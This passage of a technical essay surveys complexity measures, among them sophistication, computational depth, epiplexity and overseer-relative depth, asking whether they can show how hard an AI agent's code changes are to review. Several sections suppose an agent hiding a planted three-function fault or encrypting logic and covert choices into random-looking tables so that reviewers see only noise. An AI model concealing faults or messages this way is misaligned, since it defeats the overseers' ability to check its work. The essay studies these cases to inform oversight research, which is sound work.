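Bloem and colleagues prove that the problem can be far worse. For the finite-set form, some languages always select the set containing only the object itself as the model, so sophistication equals Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. For the form based on programs that always halt, they construct an interpreter that stops after a time limit set by the Ackermann function, which outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. Because this interpreter always halts, it is an eligible model, and its limit is high enough to run any program of practical interest to completion. In some languages, it keeps the sophistication of every object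 that isn't extremely deep below the same constant. For example, an elaborate automaton with the works of Shakespeare written into its design would add nothing to the sophistication of its output.

The paper's less formal argument uses a digital image of Monet's *Impression, Sunrise*, which one could model as an image, a painting, a Monet or this particular painting. Each model is reasonable, and nothing in the file makes one of them the true structure. Two-part descriptions can still rule out bad models, such as one that treats the file as a jazz recording. Bloem and colleagues would keep using them for this but drop the cutoff that selects a single model. In *The problem of Sophistication*, the slides for their talk, they call their arguments for giving up on a single division between structure and noise informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

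Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, defends the measure against the related charge that its definition is one arbitrary choice among many. An analyst could look for the shortest two-part description, the smallest set, or the set in which x is most typical. The models could be finite sets, probability distributions or programs that always halt. Bédard cites theorems showing that these choices give the same results up to logarithmic terms. But the theorems compare whole curves, which show the sophistication at every significance level, and they allow small shifts in that level. Where a curve drops steeply, a small shift can greatly change the score at a fixed b. The two papers are therefore compatible, because the theorems show that the whole curve is robust but don't extend this to the single score an overseer would want to read from it.

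The "relativity" in Bédard's title refers to information that an observer already has. If that information helps settle which programs halt, sophistication and depth can stop matching. Bédard's example is an unusual string cut into two halves. If the string has 1,000 bits and a Kolmogorov complexity of 800, for instance, then given the first half, the second has a sophistication of about 300 bits, but its depth converts to about 800. An overseer who already knew part of such an output would get different answers from the two measures.

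The division between structure and noise would be a poor guide to danger even if everyone agreed on it. If the agent kept a copy of one key from the key table, that key would count as noise under every sensible model because it is random, but it would be the entry a reviewer most needs to know about.

### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues tried to make the idea work by deciding in advance what counts as noise. They blur an object to remove fine detail and measure the compressed size of the result, which they call apparent complexity. The blur determines the model, which is the set of all objects that look the same after blurring.

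They tested it on a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swaps one randomly chosen pair of neighboring coffee and cream particles. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number can share a cell. Intuitively, the cup is simple at the start and after the liquids have mixed, with complicated tendrils in between.

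The team estimated entropy by compressing the full grid with gzip. They estimated complexity by replacing each cell with the average of the square around it, sorting the averages into three bands (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream), and compressing the result. In both versions, entropy rose over time, while complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew roughly in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach the peak grew with the number of cells.

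Part of this pattern was an artifact. In a smooth gradient from cream to coffee, some row of cells lies at the boundary between two bands. Tiny random fluctuations flip those cells between the bands, and the compressor has to record each flip as if it were structure. The team therefore used seven bands instead of three and, in each row, reset any cell within one band of the most common value to that value. The interacting version still rose and fell, though more noisily, while the non-interacting version became nearly flat.

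The flat curve agrees with a proof in the paper. When particles move independently, a large enough square almost certainly contains close to the expected amount of cream, which depends only on the square's row and the time. Once the small deviations are removed, the grid's size and the number of steps are enough to reconstruct the blurred picture. The evidence for the interacting version is weaker. A better compressor than gzip might compress the tendrils well too, and the paper leaves a proof as an open problem. The correction also relies on knowing that the cup started in horizontal layers.

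The blur has some justification in physics, because nearby particles affect one another and observers see large features more easily than small ones. It has much less in code, where one reversed comparison in the coupled logic could expose every record, and a blur that averaged over nearby lines would hide the reversal. A safe blur would have to preserve every detail that affects access, so making one would require finding those details, which is already the reviewer's job.

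Aaronson and colleagues suggest a more general approach of limiting the computing time both for listing the model and for finding x within it. The proof that short random programs never produce sophisticated output then no longer works, and the measure becomes computable in principle. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of structure for observers with limited computing power.

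## What changes when the observer has limited computing power?

A reviewer with a week to judge a code change cannot use a pattern that would take a century of computing to exploit. Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication count such patterns because they put no limit on how long a program may run. Several other measures add a limit, but the older ones restrict only the time a program takes to print the object, so an overseer may still be unable to find that program.

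### Time-bounded complexity and Levin's Kt

The time-bounded complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps:

$$K^t(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

Kolmogorov mentioned this version in his first paper on the subject, according to *Algorithmic statistics*. A longer time limit allows more programs, so K<sup>t</sup> never rises as t grows, and it eventually reaches K. The sample of 10,000 chess endgame entries can be stored in about 16,000 bits. Suppose a program containing the rules and a method of analysis needs only 5,000 bits. With a one-second limit, the shortest program that finishes in time probably just stores the entries, so K<sup>t</sup> is about 16,000 bits. If the limit is long enough to run the analysis, K<sup>t</sup> is at most 5,000 bits.

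Unlike K, K<sup>t</sup> is computable. An analyst can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps each and keep the shortest one that prints x. For a string of only 1,000 bits, that means running more than 2<sup>1000</sup> programs. Soviet researchers were already discussing in the 1960s whether the problem requires this brute-force search (Liu and Pass, 2020, *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

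Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, avoids fixing a time limit in advance by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, write it as

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\{|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U(p) \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

The total is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. In Sunehag's search for a 40-bit string, storing one more bit of the answer in the program makes it one bit longer but halves the maximum number of tests. The logarithm therefore falls by one, and the total stays the same.

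The logarithm also means that long running times add little to Kt. A week of computing at a billion steps per second comes to about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps, which adds only about 50 bits. If a short search program found the coupled logic in a week, the logic's Kt would be a few thousand bits plus 50, so a low Kt, like a low K, does not guarantee easy review.

Neither K<sup>t</sup> nor Kt can be smaller than K, so both still rank the table of random keys above the other three code changes.

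### Computational depth

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Depth*, remove the noise by subtraction. They define the basic computational depth of x as

$$\mathrm{bcd}^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x).$$

Random bits add equally to both terms and cancel out. The remainder is the number of bits by which x looks more complex under the time limit than it really is, which the paper calls "nonrandom" or "useful" information. The endgame sample has a computational depth of at least 11,000 bits under the one-second limit. Its depth is close to zero once the limit allows the full analysis, if the 5,000-bit program is about as short as possible. The random key table and a string of ones both score about zero.

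Logical depth fixes the number of extra bits and measures steps, and computational depth does the reverse. For the simple form of logical depth, the two describe the same curve, because logical depth at significance level b exceeds t exactly when computational depth at time limit t exceeds b. Computational depth avoids one of the earlier difficulties, which is that for some strings, raising b by a single bit makes logical depth fall from an astronomical number of steps to a modest one. For every time limit between those two numbers, computational depth stays at b + 1 bits.

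Computational depth does not capture the difficulty of the coupled logic that someone wrote line by line. That code takes about a million bits to describe with or without a time limit, so the difference is about zero. Computational depth is also uncomputable because its formula contains K.

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues also connect depth to the cost of processing an input. Suppose each string x appears with probability 2<sup>−K<sup>t</sup>(x)</sup>, so that strings with short, fast programs are common. An algorithm then runs in polynomial time on average exactly when its running time on every input is at most

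$$2^{O(\mathrm{bcd}^t(x) + \log|x|)}.$$

Polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, is the usual standard for efficient computation. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time on average can be very slow only on deep inputs. If someone had such an algorithm for checking code, it would not be very slow on any shallow submission, even one that an AI system had chosen to cause trouble. But nobody has one for deciding whether code is safe in general. A deep submission might also be quick to check, since the bound only limits how slow the algorithm can be.

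Shallow answers are easy to find as well as quick to process. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows how to solve any logical formula that has a solution of logarithmic depth. It also proves, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that no efficient procedure can increase a string's depth, a result similar to Bennett's slow growth law.

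### Liu and Pass's theorem

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because no known method for ordinary computers recovers the primes efficiently from the product. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that any exist. Goldberg and colleagues still listed their existence as an open question in October 2026.

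If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K<sup>t</sup> is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that every efficient algorithm gets K<sup>t</sup> wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, for some polynomial p and all large enough n. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit at least slightly greater than the string's length.

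One direction of the proof builds a one-way function out of K<sup>t</sup>. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert it could take a string x and search for a program of length 1 that prints x, then one of length 2, and so on. The length of the first program found would be K<sup>t</sup>(x). So if K<sup>t</sup> is hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert.

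The other direction uses pseudorandom generators. Suppose a generator turns a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the generator together form a short, fast program for the output, so the output's K<sup>t</sup> is small, while nearly every truly random string of that length has a K<sup>t</sup> of about a million. An algorithm that always computed K<sup>t</sup> correctly could tell the generator's output from random strings, which would break the generator.

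An algorithm that is right only most of the time is harder to rule out. The generator has at most 2<sup>1000</sup> outputs among 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> strings, so an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still have excellent average accuracy. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that lengthens its seed only slightly and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with good average accuracy must be right about many of them.

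An analyst who ignores a string's contents and reports its length as the estimate of K<sup>t</sup> will almost always be nearly right. For million-bit strings, this guess is within 40 bits of K<sup>t</sup> for all but about one string in a trillion. The exceptions are the strings with hidden structure, so the guess fails on the strings that anyone measuring hidden structure needs to find. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm with even a slightly better success rate than this guess could break one-way functions.

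The theorem concerns strings drawn uniformly at random. Real code is very different, and ordinary compressors find plenty of structure in it. A short program that prints x proves that x has structure, but failing to find such a program proves very little.

*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the result as a limit on what efficient procedures can recover from the input alone. An overseer may also have other information, such as the log of a run, the seed of a random number generator or the program that produced the output. An overseer who has a generator and its seed can confirm that they produce a given table by running the generator once.

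### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues published in January 2026, tries to separate structure from noise for an observer with a fixed limit on computation. Adding a time limit to sophistication does not work, because the requirement that models always halt no longer excludes a general interpreter. An interpreter with a built-in timer always halts, so it can serve as the model for every string. All the structure then moves into the details, and every string gets the same small score.

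Finzi and colleagues use probability distributions as models instead. A program P qualifies if, within T(n) steps, it can compute the probability of any n-bit string and can also generate samples from the same distribution. For a random variable X, the best model is the one that minimizes the total description length:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

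Here 𝒫<sub>T</sub> is the set of qualifying programs and 𝔼 is the average over X. The two parts of the minimum are the two measures:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

S<sub>T</sub> is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can use. H<sub>T</sub> is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that remains unpredictable even with the best model the observer has the computing power to run.

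In the earlier account-number example, stating the check-digit rule takes about 200 bits and saves 3.32 bits per number. With 50 numbers, the rule would save only 166 bits, so it is left out and the check digits count as noise. With 61 or more, it saves more bits than it takes to state, so it becomes part of the epiplexity. Larger datasets generally have higher epiplexity because they offer more savings to offset the length of a more elaborate model.

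Finzi and colleagues illustrate the split with cellular automata. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates and estimated both quantities from the training runs. The three rules they compared are equally short and take the same amount of computation to apply.

| Rule | Behavior | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Almost none |
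| 54 | Interacting patterns that are partly predictable | Medium | High |

A process can have low epiplexity because it is too hard to predict, as with Rule 30, or because it is so simple that a small model can describe it.

A bigger computing budget usually reveals more structure, but it can also let an observer do without that structure. In another experiment with rule 54, models with limited computing power did better as they learned more about the moving patterns and their collisions, and epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, models that worked through the updates one at a time did better still. These models needed only the short rule instead of the many patterns, so epiplexity fell abruptly. The same behavior could therefore score high for one overseer and low for another with more computing power.

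### Why pseudorandom output counts as noise

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator G has almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. If G stretches a random k-bit seed to n bits, and no efficient test can tell its output from random bits with an advantage above ε, then

$$H_{\mathrm{poly}} > n - 2 - n\varepsilon, \qquad S_{\mathrm{poly}} \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

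where c is a constant. For a secure generator, nε is negligible.

To see why, consider how often an efficient model can compress the generator's output by at least 20 bits. Since probabilities sum to one, no model can save 20 bits on more than one in 2<sup>20</sup> of all strings, or about one in a million. Checking whether the model saves 20 bits on a given string is an efficient test. If the model did so noticeably more often on the generator's output than on random strings, the test would tell the two apart and break the generator. The same argument applies to savings of any size, and summing over all sizes gives an average saving of at most about two bits. That saving is too small to offset the length of a long program, so the best model is barely longer than the instruction "treat every string as equally likely".

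Suppose the agent had filled its table of 2.56 million random bits from a 256-bit seed, using a generator that takes a few thousand bits to describe.

| Measure | Truly random table | Table from a random 256-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 2.56 million bits | 256 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | About 2.56 million bits | At most a few thousand bits |
| Time-bounded complexity | About 2.56 million bits | At most a few thousand bits |
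| Time-bounded entropy | About 2.56 million bits | About 2.56 million bits |
| Epiplexity | A small constant | A small constant |

The second table has low time-bounded complexity because a short, fast program can generate it. But its time-bounded entropy is high because an observer without the seed cannot use that program.

### How much structure the theory guarantees

Finzi and colleagues also prove that data with high epiplexity exists, but the guarantee is weak. If one-way functions secure against a slightly stronger class of attackers exist, then some random variables on n bits have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log n is about 20.

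The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Each data point consists of a random input followed by the function's output for that input. A model that contains the key predicts the output perfectly, but a model without it can do well for only a tiny fraction of possible keys, since otherwise it could be used to tell the function's outputs from random ones. There are fewer than 2<sup>s+1</sup> programs of at most s bits. If that number times the fraction is below one, then for some key none of these programs predicts well, and the best model for that key must be longer than s bits.

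The usual security assumption is only that the fraction shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, so the argument can safely cover only polynomially many programs. This limits s to the order of log n. The same counting argument would allow a larger s under a stronger security assumption.

The theorem gives a lower bound, so real data could have far more structure, and Finzi and colleagues note that some natural data appears to. But the proof does not identify which key works. As with sophistication, the theorem shows that complicated objects exist without providing a certified example on which to test an instrument.

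### Structured for its author, noise to its overseer

Suppose the agent encrypts the coupled logic with a fresh random key and submits the result as another table of apparently random digits. The table contains 200 interacting functions that the agent can read with its key, but for a reviewer without the key, it has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, just like a table of real keys. A low epiplexity score therefore does not show that behavior is simple.

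Measuring entropy as well as epiplexity helps a little. The repeated edit is low in both, so an overseer could distinguish it from output that looks like noise and demand an explanation for the latter. For example, the overseer could require the agent to provide the seed for a table of test data. But ordinary work also contains arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables or the order of functions. If the agent used encrypted bits to make those choices, the result would look no noisier than if it had made them at random.

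Producing apparent noise also takes little computation. A fast generator turns 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into 2.56 million. Time-bounded entropy therefore has no equivalent of the slow growth law, which prevents a fast process from creating depth.

Extra information can reverse the effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) observes that simulated market data may have high epiplexity for an observer who sees only the prices, and that the score can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes that a deterministic transformation can also expose structure that a limited observer couldn't reach before, even though it adds no information in the classical sense. Decrypting the table would expose such structure to the reviewer, and a good explanation of the coupled logic might too.

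The order in which the observer receives information matters too. For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof that this symmetry fails under time limits if one-way functions exist. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for time-bounded entropy, using a one-way function that pairs each input with exactly one output. An observer who sees the input first can compute the output, so the output holds no surprise, but one who sees the output first cannot efficiently recover the input, so the same pair looks more random. A log that records an agent's inputs before its results could therefore be easier to predict than one that records the results first.

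### A score for a population, not a transcript

Epiplexity applies to a random variable X. Finzi and colleagues usually take X to be a whole dataset of many independent samples, whereas a reviewer often has to judge a single code change. The difference affects the theorem about pseudorandom output, which assumes a random seed. If X is instead one fixed table of such output, a model can contain the seed that produced it. The same digits then have up to a few thousand bits of epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy.

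The same thing happens if an agent uses one fixed key for all its encrypted messages. A model that contains the key is short and fast, so the definition allows it even if no overseer could discover it. The definition limits the time needed to run a model but not to find it. A trained network would probably fail to find the key, and an estimate based on it would count the messages as noise. In this case, the estimate would reflect what the overseer can actually work out better than the formal score does.

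An overseer who wants to use epiplexity must therefore choose a population, such as all the code changes an agent makes in a month. The score describes the population as a whole, so it would barely differ if one change in 100,000 contained a backdoor.

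## Can depth be defined relative to a particular overseer?

If two reviewers each have a week to judge a code change, one who helped write the program can judge it much better than one who didn't. A limit on computing time doesn't capture this difference. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag of Google DeepMind extends logical depth to systems that start with stored knowledge.

### Depth from a given starting point

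Bennett used one universal computer both to measure the length of programs and to count their steps. Sunehag still measures length on a fixed reference computer, but counts the work done in the system under study, which could be a chess engine, a language model or a team. The system starts in a state r, which includes everything it has stored, such as an opening book or trained weights. It receives the task's public context x, such as a chess position, and possibly an extra input p, such as a hint. An evaluator then decides whether the output reaches a required level of performance, q.

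The least work is the smallest amount of work with which the system can succeed, given a suitable hint of at most λ bits:

$$w_r^q(\lambda) = \min\{\mathrm{Work}(r; x, p) : |p| \le \lambda,\ \text{the output reaches level } q\}.$$

It is infinite if no such hint leads to success. To get the depth, Sunehag sets λ just above C, the length of the shortest program that produces an acceptable answer from x on the reference computer:

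$$d_r^q(s) = w_r^q(C + s).$$

The margin s corresponds to the significance level. If the system is the reference computer, with nothing stored and only one acceptable answer, this definition reduces to the simple form of logical depth.

Work-bounded complexity reverses the question. It fixes the amount of work, w, and gives the length of the shortest hint that is then sufficient:

$$K_r^q(w) = \min\{\lambda : w_r^q(\lambda) \le w\}.$$

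Grasp is the set of performance levels the system can reach at each work budget under a fixed limit on hints. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by doing a lot of work, which Sunehag calls grind.

### Searching for a 20-bit string

In Sunehag's search for the one string that a test accepts, the hint is the string's first λ bits. The procedure tries the accepted string last, so the least work needed to find a 20-bit string is exactly 2<sup>20−λ</sup> tests.

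| Bits in the hint | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

With a budget of 1,000 tests, the work-bounded complexity is 11 bits, because a 10-bit hint would leave 1,024 candidates.

These numbers depend on the procedure as well as the string. A procedure that searched in reverse order would find the last string, twenty ones, on its first test. The numbers also measure least work rather than depth. A program for the search might take 300 bits, and a hint of that length could easily contain a 20-bit answer. Depth becomes large only when the target is much longer than the search program. For a 1,000-bit target and a margin of 20 bits, the same procedure would need at least 2<sup>680</sup> tests.

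### What stored knowledge saves

Work-reducing information is stored information that lowers the least work while everything else stays the same. If r<sup>+</sup> is the state with the information and r<sup>−</sup> the state without it, the saving is

$$\Delta = w_{r^-}^q(\lambda) - w_{r^+}^q(\lambda).$$

One of Sunehag's examples is a machine that reports whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Starting from scratch, it takes n + 1 steps to read n bits and an end marker, or 1,000,001 steps for a million bits. If it has already stored the answer for the first n − 1 bits and its place in the string, it takes two steps, to read the last bit and the end marker.

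A stored method can save work too. In cellular automaton 102, each cell's next value is the sum of its own value and its right-hand neighbor's, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Predicting a cell 1,024 updates ahead by simulation takes 524,800 cell updates. But whenever the number of updates T is a power of two, most terms cancel, leaving

$$a_i(T) = a_i(0) \oplus a_{i+T}(0),$$

where ⊕ is the same kind of addition. A system that has this formula only has to move along the starting row and add two cells.

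A reviewer of the coupled logic would likewise benefit from knowing a property that all 200 functions preserve. Sunehag treats finding such a shortcut as a separate task with its own depth, which he calls acquisition depth. The shortcut also needs a justification, such as a proof, because checking its answers by full simulation would require the work it was meant to avoid.

### Putting an overseer in the system's place

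The next step is not Sunehag's. Let the system be an overseer o who already knows k, and let the task be to reach the correct verdict on a behavior x. The least work is then

$$w_{o,k}(x;\lambda) = \min\{\mathrm{Work}_o(k; x, p) : |p| \le \lambda,\ o \text{ gives the correct verdict on } x\}.$$

As it stands, this definition fails on bare verdicts, as logical depth did, because the hint can be the verdict itself, "safe" or "unsafe". Sunehag warns that this problem arises with any input long enough to contain the answer.

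One remedy is to require evidence along with the verdict. Suppose three of the 200 functions jointly expose a record, and a reviewer who rejects the change has to name them. The reviewer examines the functions in sets of three, spending a minute on each set. Naming each function takes eight bits.

| Hint | Sets left to examine | Longest possible review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,313,400 | 21,890 hours |
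| One of the functions (8 bits) | 19,701 | 328 hours |
| Two of the functions (16 bits) | 198 | 3.3 hours |
| All three (24 bits) | 1 | 1 minute |

A hint for an approval has no culprits to name, but *instance complexity* offers a way to rule out empty hints. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* explains that researchers introduced this measure to study single cases of a yes-or-no problem. The instance complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that answers it correctly and, on every other case, either answers correctly or replies "don't know". *Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) points out that without the condition on other cases, a program that always printed the one right bit would qualify. Under this rule, a hint could still approve one exact change and give "don't know" for all others, but it would have to identify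 that change, which could take about a million bits for the coupled logic. A shorter hint has to be a rule that is right about every change it covers.

The definition also needs an error rate. Sunehag defines a reliable work budget as the least work that lets a system succeed with a chosen probability over its random choices. If the probability is also taken over a mix of safe and unsafe behaviors, and no hints are allowed, this budget is the work the overseer needs to assess a behavior.

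Depth now differs between the producer and the overseer. The handwritten coupled logic has low logical depth, but judging it could take a newcomer thousands of hours. An agent that planted the fault on purpose already knows the three functions and could judge it in a minute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats this gap as part of the problem scalable oversight has to solve, since the overseer has far fewer resources and may be unable to reproduce the computation under review.

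If the overseer is a person working with an AI monitor, the human work and the machine work have no common unit. Sunehag handles this by finding the least human work needed under a cap on machine work, and the least machine work needed under a cap on human work. A better monitor might cut a review from 40 hours of a person's time to four while using far more computation.

### Who would find the hint?

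Because least work is a minimum over all hints, a behavior counts as shallow for an overseer whenever a good hint exists, even if nobody has it. Sunehag gives an upper limit on the cost of searching for one. There are 2<sup>λ+1</sup> − 1 binary strings of at most λ bits, so if trying one takes at most T, the whole search takes at most

$$W_{\text{setup}} + (2^{\lambda+1} - 1)\,T.$$

Trying every hint of up to 20 bits, at a minute each, would take about four years, and each extra bit doubles the time. The searcher also needs a test for whether a hint has worked.

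The AI system under review is often best placed to supply a hint, but its hint may be misleading. The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore bases acceptance only on passed checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one in ten and the checks are independent, a false claim has a one-in-a-million chance of passing six. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that the overseer has another advantage because it controls the execution of the model that makes the argument.

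When the overseer is itself a language model, a tester can measure what a hint is worth to it. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, adapts Levin's Kt by putting the language model in the place of the universal computer. For a given output z, he samples the model's thinking and, at each possible stopping point t, computes

$$-\log_2 P(z \mid \text{the first } t \text{ tokens of thinking}) + \log_2(\text{cost of } t \text{ tokens}).$$

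He takes the minimum over t and then the median over many samples. A prompt's value is how much it lowers this median. A value of 10 bits means that reproducing the output without the prompt typically takes 1,024 times as many tokens. The model's token probabilities are enough to estimate it.

Pass's measure has the same problem with bare verdicts. If a monitor would output "safe" half the time without reasoning, no prompt can score more than one bit for that verdict, however much careful reasoning the prompt saves. The tester would have to choose an output that includes the evidence, such as the names of the three functions.

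For a safe change, a short and convincing hint may not exist at all. A conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *a computational no coincidence principle* (2025) bears on this. It concerns circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. Some of these circuits have the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs, the chance of this would be about

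$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

or one in 10<sup>445</sup> for n = 10. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reasonably short advice string that leads some fast verifier to accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no advice string does.

"No request ever exposes a forbidden record" is a claim of the same form. The center has not proved the conjecture, and replacing 99% with 100% would make it equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Even if the conjecture is true, the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. The limit on its mistakes applies to random circuits, and an AI agent does not choose its code at random.

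### Who knows the correct verdict?

The definition refers to the correct verdict, so somebody has to know that verdict before measuring anything. Testers who plant faults in some changes know that those changes are unsafe. They can be less sure about the other changes, which may contain faults that nobody planted.

Sunehag works out what happens when the available evaluator is imperfect. Within any given work budget,

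$$\text{measured success} - \text{true success} = P(\text{false pass}) - P(\text{false fail}).$$

If an evaluator marks a wrong verdict as right in 6% of cases and a right verdict as wrong in 2%, an overseer with a measured accuracy of 94% is right only 90% of the time. An error of that size could hide a breakdown point.

Some imperfect evaluators still give usable limits on the work needed to meet a goal. Sunehag calls a test sound if every answer that passes meets the real goal, and complete if every answer that meets the goal passes. Passing a sound test therefore takes at least as much work as meeting the goal, and passing a complete test takes at most as much. Requiring an actual request that exposes a forbidden record is a sound test of the verdict "unsafe". Requiring a computer-checked proof is a sound test of "safe", provided the specification states the access policy correctly. The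 proof test is not complete, because an overseer may be right without being able to produce a proof.

Repeated attempts are also much less useful without a reliable evaluator. In one of Sunehag's examples, two models need the same amount of work to give the right answer when the input dictates which tokens they choose. When they sample tokens instead, one succeeds on 10% of attempts and the other on 40%, so they need 22 and 5 attempts respectively to reach 90% reliability. These figures assume an exact checker that picks out the first correct answer, which an overseer trying to reach a verdict usually lacks.

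### Can anyone prove that a review must take long?

If a reviewer reaches the right verdict in six hours with a 16-bit hint, the least work needed at that hint length is at most six hours, so one successful review sets an upper limit. Fixing the hint length in advance also avoids the need to compute C, which is impossible in general. Unlike logical depth, the construction can therefore show that a behavior is shallow.

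A lower limit has to cover every hint of the permitted length. For a software monitor with a fixed random seed, a tester could run all 2,097,151 hints of up to 20 bits, stopping each run at the work limit. A 100-bit limit would allow about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> hints, too many to run. Human reviewers remember earlier attempts, so a tester can't repeat the experiment on the same person even with short hints.

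Sunehag proves that if an algorithm can list a system's bounded runs, then for any work budget there are tasks the system can't complete within it. He constructs such a task by listing every output the system could produce within the budget and accepting only an output that isn't on the list. This construction doesn't work when the overseer outputs only a verdict, because there are only two possible verdicts and any working overseer can output either.

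A lower limit on the work required is easier to prove when the system can learn only through countable queries. In another of Sunehag's examples, each of n roles has exactly one suitable worker, and each trial reveals whether one worker suits one role. Any deterministic procedure needs n(n − 1)/2 trials in the worst case, or 19,900 for 200 workers, although anyone with the finished list can fill a role in one action. A reviewer who could only test the 200 functions in sets of three would need all 1,313,400 tests to rule out a three-way fault, since the fault might lie in any set left untested. But a reviewer who can read the code might find a shortcut, so this limit applies only to review by such tests.

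## Which of these measures can be estimated on real behavior?

In general, nobody can compute the shortest program that outputs an agent's transcript, or prove that no reviewer could have judged the transcript faster. Testers therefore have to use computable substitutes, which range from running gzip to training two language models. Several of these mostly measure how long the transcript is.

### Compressed length

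The easiest substitute for Kolmogorov complexity to compute is the size of a compressed file. Running gzip on a 10,000-line code change takes a fraction of a second. But the compressed size is only an upper limit on the complexity. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that a computable search, however long it runs, overestimates the complexity of infinitely many strings by more than any amount chosen in advance. Vitányi still considers compressors a fair stand-in for natural data, assuming that such data contain mostly patterns a good compressor can find, and nothing like the digits of pi, which look random but can be generated by a short program. An AI agent can break that assumption with one call to a pseudorandom generator.

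Ordinary compressors also miss simpler patterns. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, object that popular compressors exploit only statistical regularities, chiefly repetitions within a sliding window. Gzip's window is 32 kilobytes. If a log contains the same 100-kilobyte file listing twice in a row, the first copy is too far back for gzip to match, and the second takes up about as much space as the first. A compressor with a window of several megabytes, such as xz, needs a few hundred bytes at most for the second copy, so switching compressors could nearly halve the log's score.

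A language model can serve as a compressor too. Encoding a token to which the model gives probability p takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The total is the model's summed prediction loss on the text. The calculation takes seconds on a modern graphics processor for a model with a billion parameters and a transcript of 100,000 tokens. The result is again an upper limit, but only for someone who already has the model's weights. Code that the model has memorized takes almost no bits to encode, however intricate it is.

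Both kinds of total grow with length. If a model needs 1.5 bits per token to encode an agent's ordinary writing, 100,000 tokens take 150,000 bits and 200,000 tokens take 300,000. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but random keys then rank highest again.

### Decompression time

If a compressed file is used to approximate the shortest program, the time it takes to decompress can be used to estimate logical depth. Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) tried this in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* on 56 black-and-white pictures of 600 by 600 pixels. They compressed each picture as a PNG file, reduced the file further with two optimizing programs, and timed the decompression at least 30 times in random order. To reduce timing noise, they shut down background services, warmed up the processor and cleared the cache between runs.

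The largest compressed file was 159.8 times the size of the smallest, while the slowest decompression took only 2.46 times as long as the fastest. The rankings by file size and decompression time were not significantly correlated. Images of microprocessors, faces, engines and fractals ranked as the deepest, and random-looking and single-color images as the shallowest, as Bennett's theory suggests. However, the researchers judged these results against their own sense of which pictures were complex.

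The pictures had to be the same size, because decompression time grew in proportion to image size for both blank and random images. When the team added random lines to a white image until it was nearly black, the times also rose and fell in jumps, perhaps because the compressor switched from exploiting one kind of regularity to another.

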